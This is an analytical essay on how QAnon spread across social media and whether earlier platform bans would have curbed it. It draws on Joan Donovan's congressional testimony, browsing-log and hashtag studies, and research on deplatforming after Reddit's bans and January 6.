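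The researchers also read through the browsing histories of 14 visitors to find out how they had got there. Thirteen were already reading far-right material that was about as radical or conspiratorial as the QAnon sites. Ten of these had happened on the sites, typically through a link on social media, in an email or on another conservative news site, and three had gone looking for them. (The fourteenth read everything from far-right blogs to communist gaming forums, and may have been a content moderator.)

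One of the three searched for "qanon" on a small search engine and then became a regular reader of a QAnon site. This resembles what Donovan described, but Moore and colleagues thought personal interest explained such cases better than manipulation by algorithms. They also looked at four Biden supporters. One had read about QAnon in a mainstream news article, googled it and landed on a QAnon site. This supports Donovan's point about responsiveness, although most such visits were brief and led to nothing further.

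These results count against the idea that software drew large numbers of ordinary people from harmless topics into QAnon. They are weaker evidence on Facebook groups, Donovan's main concern. The logs recorded that someone was on Facebook but not what appeared in the feed, and they did not cover apps. They also begin after Facebook and Twitter had started removing QAnon accounts. Most of the visits behind the 3.7% figure were to conservative news sites that repeated QAnon themes among much else, so a visitor might have read one without encountering any QAnon material.

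The evidence for Donovan's claim is therefore strongest for Facebook's group recommendations, and for people whose politics were already close to QAnon's. None of it shows how large the groups would have been without those recommendations.

### The hashtag rally against John McCain

Hashtags also let followers reach strangers, because anyone who clicks on or searches for a tag can see posts by people they don't follow. An Associated Press analysis carried by Sentinel Colorado found that public Instagram posts tagged #QAnon got an average of 1.27 million likes and comments a week in July 2020. Some were news stories, but most of the popular ones supported QAnon, Trump or far-right causes.

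Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who has studied QAnon, described how its followers organized a "hashtag rally", in which many accounts tweet the same tag at once. On May 11, 2018, they flooded the Twitter account of Senator John McCain, a Republican critic of Trump who had brain cancer, with pro-Trump images and memes suggesting he would soon die. He died that August. The tweets carried dozens of QAnon hashtags, and 97% of them mentioned Trump's account, apparently to get his attention.

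An anonymous researcher on Twitter traced one of the tags, #OPMAYFLOWER2018, to a private Facebook group. Its administrators had posted step-by-step instructions dividing followers into teams and assigning each team hashtags to tweet at McCain. Anyone watching only Twitter might have mistaken the tweets for spontaneous anger, because the planning took place in the kind of private group that Donovan said researchers could not see into.

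The McCain rally, which is Starbird's example, fits one of Donovan's claims badly. Donovan said at the House hearing that coordinated posting could fool the platforms' algorithms, but that people with very few resources could not really use it because it depended on paid posters. She was talking about networks of partisan news sites, whereas the rally seems to have needed little more than a Facebook group, clear instructions and enough willing followers. Starbird's description doesn't show whether the rally won QAnon any new supporters.

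### #SaveTheChildren

In the summer of 2020, QAnon followers took up #SaveTheChildren, a hashtag belonging to the charity Save the Children. Researchers call this hashtag hijacking. In the McCain rally, followers had used QAnon's own tags to bother an enemy, but #SaveTheChildren came with a message few people would argue against. A parent could share a post about trafficking without having heard of Q, and anyone who clicked on the tag might find claims about the cabal next to appeals for donations.

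Melanie Smith of Graphika said at the House hearing that because child trafficking is real, the first post someone sees may not look absurd, and the platforms may then lead them to more conspiratorial ones. Donovan did not discuss #SaveTheChildren in her answers that day, and her Senate statement does not mention hashtags. Fagan, her co-author on the Capitol attack study, produced her team's case study of #SaveTheChildren.

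*Misinformation or Activism* (2021), a conference paper, looks most closely at the period itself. It is based on 1,400 Instagram posts from 2020, which the researchers read for recurring themes. They concluded that the movement had more to do with political identity and moral panic, meaning exaggerated public alarm about a threat to society, than with support for human rights. In their view, the panic brought very different communities together and served as a gateway to QAnon. Reading posts is a sensible way to study what people said they were doing, but measuring how many of them moved on to QAnon would require following the same people over time.

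FitzGerald and Graham (2024), in *#SaveTheChildren*, measured how widely such posts spread, but later and on another platform. They collected 121,984 posts with the hashtag from Twitter, now X, between January 2022 and March 2023, and sorted 500 of the most popular by theme. QAnon's core beliefs were the most common theme, followed by donations to the charity. Conspiratorial posts got an average of 458 reposts, compared with 229 for the others, but both groups got about the same number of likes.

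The medians were much closer, at 66 and 44, so a few very successful posts account for much of the difference. Three quarters of the posts in the collection got no reposts, so these figures describe only the popular ones. FitzGerald and Graham called their work a pilot study, and it provides little evidence about the summer of 2020, but it does show that the hijacking lasted. In 2023, after the football player Damar Hamlin collapsed during a game, the tag increasingly appeared alongside #DiedSuddenly, which is used to promote the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines are causing widespread cardiac arrests among young people.

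*Source Hacking*, by Donovan and Friedberg, describes a similar technique called "keyword squatting", one of four that manipulators use to hide where a false story came from so that journalists will repeat it. The name comes from the practice of registering web addresses in the hope that they will become valuable. A keyword squatter creates accounts or posts around a term to control what people find when they search for it later. In one case from 2017, Facebook removed a page associated with a Boston chapter of the anti-fascist movement Antifa, and impostors set up two fake "Boston Antifa" pages that mocked its views. A YouTuber who made parody videos under that name was interviewed on Fox News as a genuine member.

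QAnon is not among the report's case studies, so applying the term to its hashtags is an interpretation. The term fits #SaveTheChildren in one respect, since people searching for the charity's work could find QAnon's claims instead. But the Boston impostors knew they were pretending, whereas many of the people who posted about saving children probably meant it. The term fits the McCain rally less well, because people aimed those tweets at McCain and Trump and did not pose as anyone else.

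## The argument that the platforms acted too late

Donovan's main complaint about the social media companies was that they acted too late. In a written statement to Congress in October 2020, she said their "inaction allowed QAnon to amass a large and dedicated following over years". Reddit had banned its QAnon forums two years before she testified, and Facebook had banned the movement nine days before.

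### What the companies did, and when

- March 2018: Reddit closed CBTS_Stream, its first major QAnon forum, for inciting violence, according to Mapping Militants, a research project on violent groups.
- September 12, 2018: Reddit banned GreatAwakening, another large QAnon forum.
- 2019: YouTube deleted tens of thousands of QAnon videos and changed its software to recommend QAnon channels less, The Daily Beast reported.
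- July 2020: Twitter removed 7,000 accounts, according to the British anti-extremism group Hope not Hate.
- August 2020: Facebook removed more than 790 groups, 100 pages and 1,500 ads, and blocked over 300 hashtags on Facebook and Instagram. PBS reported that another 1,950 groups, 440 pages and 10,000 Instagram accounts stayed up with restrictions.
- October 6, 2020: Facebook banned QAnon pages, groups and Instagram accounts even if they did not discuss violence. It had already removed more than 1,500 pages and groups that did, according to ASIS International's *Facebook Bans QAnon Groups and Pages*.
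- October 15, 2020: YouTube (2020) announced that it would remove more conspiracy theory content "used to justify real-world violence". The new rule covered videos that harassed people by accusing them of belonging to the cabal, but it did not ban QAnon outright.
- January 2021: After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube also suspended Trump.

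YouTube did more before 2020 than Donovan's word "inaction" suggests. According to Axios' *YouTube cracks down on QAnon, citing real-world violence* (2020), the company said its earlier changes had cut views of QAnon content from search and recommendations by 80%. That is a large drop, but the number of views that remained can't be calculated without a starting figure.

Donovan's case depends on the claims that QAnon relied on the big platforms, that the companies had plenty of warning, that they were able to act, and that acting sooner would have limited the damage. She made these claims in different places and never set them out as a single argument.

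### How much QAnon needed the big platforms

Donovan wrote that harmful campaigns had used the platforms "as infrastructure", and she told Right Wing Watch, a group that monitors the American right, to think of QAnon's networks as "the rails upon which misinformation is driven". Over three years, followers had joined the same groups and subscribed to the same accounts, and they could use those connections to spread a new rumor about wildfires or an election. Deleting the rumor would leave the connections in place for the next one.

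Two weeks after the Capitol attack, Donovan told the podcast Big Tech (2021) that QAnon networks Facebook had tried to remove had learned to "go camo" by blending into groups about other subjects, and that they had helped to promote Stop the Steal. The main Stop the Steal group on Facebook had 330,000 members when she checked. After Facebook shut it down, supporters formed local groups. She joked that this was "Donovan's first law of disinformation", which holds that disinformation will infect a company's whole product if the company lets it fester for long enough.

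Facebook's QAnon groups had "millions of followers", according to Fortune (2020), which was already enough people to spread a rumor widely.

However, Q posted on 8kun, which the large companies did not control. Melanie Smith of Graphika told the House Intelligence Committee that believers formed their convictions on fringe sites and used mainstream social media to spread them and win support. If so, an earlier ban by the big platforms might have limited QAnon's reach without ending the movement.

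### The warnings and the companies' defense

The companies had warnings well before 2020. The FBI had labeled QAnon a domestic terrorist threat by August 2019, according to Fortune. At the hearing, committee chairman Adam Schiff cited a man accused of murdering a New York mob boss in March 2019 because he thought the victim belonged to the "deep state". Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, told Marketplace (2020) that people had been warning the platforms about QAnon for years. Representative Jackie Speier asked why other companies were only just "waking up to it" when Reddit had seen the problem in 2018.

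Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Donovan acknowledged that the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville looked like an ominous warning only because of what happened later. A follower's violence also gave platforms a reason to remove threats, but not necessarily everyone who discussed Q.

In August 2020, Facebook said QAnon did not meet its "rigorous" criteria for a dangerous organization, and Mother Jones (2020) reported that supporters could keep posting as long as they broke no other rule. In Donovan's account, the companies had argued for years that everyone has a right to share their beliefs. Facebook also defended letting politicians speak to the public "warts and all". Cindy Otis, the former CIA officer on the panel, told the committee that the companies often mistook harmful content for personal political opinion, especially when Americans posted it.

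Smith's testimony is a better defense of the companies. She said that a "vast proportion" of QAnon content broke no rule, which made it harder to deal with than Islamic State propaganda. A moderator could recognize an execution video at once, but had a much harder time judging a post about why a celebrity had visited Epstein's island, even if its author meant it as evidence of the cabal.

Facebook's October ban removed groups and pages for representing QAnon, so moderators no longer had to find a threat in each one. Facebook could have written such a rule in 2018. But the rule also removes people who have threatened nobody, and the companies had a reasonable case for hesitating while the movement was small and most of its members were only talking.

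Donovan told the committee that the platforms were "capable when they want to be". Facebook moved from partial restrictions to a ban in under two months, which suggests that policy had held it back more than technology had. But the August measures faltered because of "spotty enforcement", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *YouTube joins Twitter and Facebook to ban QAnon content*. Donovan said it would take time for moderation to become part of the design of social media.

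### What happened after Reddit's bans

Reddit's bans are the closest thing to a test of early action, because the company imposed them before QAnon was a year old. They worked on Reddit itself. *The Gospel According to Q* (2021) tracked activity in the site's QAnon forums and found that only Qult_Headquarters, where people debunk the theory, was still regularly active.

Some followers went elsewhere. CBTS_Stream's organizer started a YouTube channel, according to Mapping Militants. Others used Voat, a smaller site that worked much like Reddit. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 3,727 interactions in related Voat communities in the 90 days before Reddit banned GreatAwakening and 36,051 in the 90 days after. Ahmed did not match individual users between the sites. The share of posts about moving rose from 0.11% to 0.43%, a difference that could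 be due to chance.

Monti and colleagues studied the migration in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023). Only part of the GreatAwakening community moved to Voat. By Ahmed's summary, its members were more likely to rebuild their old connections there than members of FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking fat people that Reddit had banned in 2015. When Voat closed, roughly half of its QAnon users moved again, to the site Poal, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023).

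Opponents of bans can fairly say that bans displaced people without changing their minds. But followers who went to Voat had fewer strangers to recruit, while YouTube, which had not banned them, offered a bigger audience than Reddit had. The Reddit case therefore supports early action by all the large platforms more than it supports a ban by one company alone. This evidence is limited because none of these studies counted how many Reddit users took QAnon to Facebook or YouTube.

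Donovan also told Big Tech that people use several platforms at once, and that a ban does not move a whole community from one to another. This weakens the objection that bans only push followers elsewhere, because many already had accounts on other platforms. It also means Facebook could not have contained QAnon by itself.

### January 6 and the bans that followed

The big companies did not act at nearly the same time until after the attack on the Capitol. Donovan said she and other researchers had expected trouble that day, because movements become dangerous when their members think institutions have left them no way forward. Around 60 failed court cases had given Trump's supporters that impression, and Trump repeated the message in his speech.

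Donovan thought Facebook had made a "strategically bad decision" by exempting politicians from its rules, because a politician with a large online following can direct people to act. An earlier QAnon ban would not have dealt with that problem. Her later study of the Capitol attack recorded QAnon as a motive for few of the defendants.

In the best-known study of Twitter's purge, *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (Nature, 2024), McCabe and colleagues followed more than 500,000 users from June 2020 to February 2021. The share of tweets linking to misinformation fell sharply after the purge, as Miller and Hendrix (2024) explain in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*. People who had followed the banned accounts had fewer such posts to pass on, and some QAnon followers left voluntarily. The number of people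 in the study who shared QAnon content fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

The researchers could not reliably say how much of the drop the purge had caused. News of the attack and the end of Trump's presidency could also have changed what people posted. Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, called the paper "methodologically strong" but told Miller and Hendrix that a rise in misinformation on other platforms might have offset the fall on Twitter.

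Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, found little sign of such a move. They followed people who had given their Twitter names in a 2020 survey, judged each person's politics from the news sites they linked to, and compared them with Reddit accounts that had linked to similar news before the purge. The Twitter users became more polarized immediately afterward, returned to their earlier level within a few weeks, and then grew more moderate. The number of accounts that linked to the alternative platforms Gab, BitChute or Parler rose from 16 before the purge to 23 afterward.

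This is reassuring about ordinary Twitter users, but less so about QAnon's keenest followers. Of the 1,778 accounts the researchers collected, 443 were no longer active by April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. Some of these users may have moved to another platform without first posting a link to it.

In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues analyzed more than 400 million tweets about vaccines and reached a gloomier conclusion. The purge reduced activity among the communities it targeted, but their remaining tweets got more retweets per follower and linked to less reliable websites. Vaccine-skeptical communities produced about 25% of the tweets before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation, and about 60% by the end of 2022.

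Their explanation is that anyone on Twitter can retweet anyone else, so neighboring communities can keep spreading material after the company removes its original source. The rise shows that removing accounts failed to keep the claims they had made from spreading over the following two years. It doesn't show that moderation backfired, because the worldwide vaccination campaign began at around the same time and gave skeptics much more to argue about. McCabe and colleagues measured a fall in all kinds of misinformation over a few weeks, so both results can be correct.

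Bans seem to work better against well-known individuals. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) compared influencers whom platforms had removed with others removed later. Attention to the removed influencers fell, even on measures that did not depend on any one platform. A similar drop would have helped against QAnon's main promoters, though the movement also had thousands of minor accounts.

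The people who do move may become more extreme. *No Easy Way Out* cites research on users of The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, who posted less on their own website after Reddit's ban but showed more hostility and signs of radicalization. In *Where Have QAnon Supporters Gone*, a January 2021 radio report by Bond, extremism researcher Jared Holt said QAnon followers on Gab and Telegram were walking into an "incubator for radicalization". Smith nevertheless called Twitter's purge "a pretty big success", because new communities were less likely to come across QAnon. Her standard is the right one for judging whether earlier bans would have limited QAnon's growth, but it leaves out the danger from a smaller and angrier group.

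The companies later reversed some of their decisions. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and restored Trump's account the next month. On November 23, Twitter stopped enforcing its rules against medical misinformation, according to Broniatowski and colleagues. Meta and YouTube restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025. That year, YouTube said it would offer a way to return to creators banned under its old COVID-19 and election rules.

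These reversals support one of Donovan's broader points, that the public should not have to depend on what the companies choose to do. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tracking QAnon* quotes her as saying in February 2021 that platforms needed to be more transparent and that "we need regulation so that they know what the guard-rails are".

### What Donovan wanted instead

Donovan borrowed a comparison with tobacco from Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, who had argued that the social media and tobacco industries both modified their products to make them more addictive. Donovan was more interested in second-hand smoke. Lawmakers had stopped treating smoking as purely a personal choice once they accepted that it harmed other people, and she thought they should view misinformation the same way. She named four groups that misinformation burdened: journalists, health workers, civil society organizations,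 and police and other emergency workers. In Oregon, for example, the police had begged residents to stop calling in false rumors about the wildfires.

Comparing false claims to smoke helps show who is harmed, but it helps less in deciding what to ban. Regulators can measure the smoke in a room without considering anyone's opinions, but someone has to judge whether a claim is false before treating it as pollution.

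Her most practical suggestion was for platforms to hire librarians to improve search results on subjects where people could lose their money or their lives because of bad information. She described a website that appeared to offer COVID-19 relief in Maryland but actually collected people's details for a firm selling legal services. A search engine might favor whatever was "fresh and relevant", but a librarian could put the real government page first. This could have helped someone who searched for Epstein or child trafficking and found QAnon, but it would not have affected claims inside private Facebook groups.

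Donovan also wanted advertisers to disclose who was behind an ad and who had paid for it. QAnon did use ads, and Facebook removed 1,500 of them, but most of the ways it spread were free.

Representative Peter Welch asked Donovan about creating a new agency and about Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post and for their decisions to remove it. She favored an agency that would study how misinformation affected other parts of society and then recommend what to do. Nina Jankowicz, the disinformation researcher on the panel, wanted a stronger agency that could write rules for the platforms or check whether they enforced their own rules fairly.

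Donovan advised against a major rewrite of Section 230 "without a plan for how to go ahead". This caution was sensible, because although a rewrite might have let people whom QAnon had falsely accused sue the platforms, many of QAnon's claims were lawful speech, and companies afraid of lawsuits could have removed a lot of harmless material as well. By January 2021 she was more critical of the law, calling it "a policy of decontrol". She said any platform with 500,000 users should have a moderation policy to keep incitement, harassment and disinformation from being profitable, with separate rules for politicians.

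### Free speech and the question of proof

Representative Jim Himes asked who would decide what counted as misinformation. He recalled President Obama's promise that Americans could keep their health insurance plans, which turned out to be untrue, and asked whether Zuckerberg should have acted against it. Himes had grown up in Latin America in the 1970s and distrusted governments that said they were fighting misinformation. He thought asking technology executives to do it for them was a "pretty lame way" around the First Amendment.

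Walker (2020) made a similar case in *You Can't Always Trust What You Hear Online*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He saw constitutional problems in treating conspiracy theories like second-hand smoke. He also rejected Donovan's complaint that journalists had to clean up after the platforms. Checking rumors and politicians' claims had always been journalists' job, he argued, and they were more likely to get it right than a Facebook moderator. He thought moderation should be kept mainly for threats, organized harassment and fraud.

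Donovan wrote in answer to the free speech objection that "There is no such personal right to be misinformed", but this misses the legal difficulty. The First Amendment limits what the government can do about speech, and American courts generally protect false statements unless they are something like fraud or defamation. Facebook could ban QAnon because it is a private company, but a law ordering it to do so would probably have failed in court.

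Her proposals are easier to defend than that sentence. An agency that only studies and recommends does not censor anyone, and neither does a librarian who moves a reliable page up the search results. Walker's objection applies more strongly to Jankowicz's rule-making agency and to Donovan's later demand that platforms have policies against disinformation. Donovan also argued that every hour journalists spent on a hoax was an hour lost to other reporting. Walker did not really answer that argument, though Donovan gave no figures for the time lost.

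Himes also challenged Jankowicz to show that the harm would not have happened without social media. She cited the plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer. Walker replied that armed groups had made such plans long before Facebook, and that the FBI had learned of this one through social media.

Donovan gave her own view on Big Tech three months later. She said arguments about impact had "dogged" her field, and that researchers should focus more on how people decide what to do, such as whether to spend $400 on a flight to Washington to save Trump. Asking people about such decisions can reveal which online claims they acted on, but not whether they would have stayed at home if Facebook had banned QAnon in 2018.
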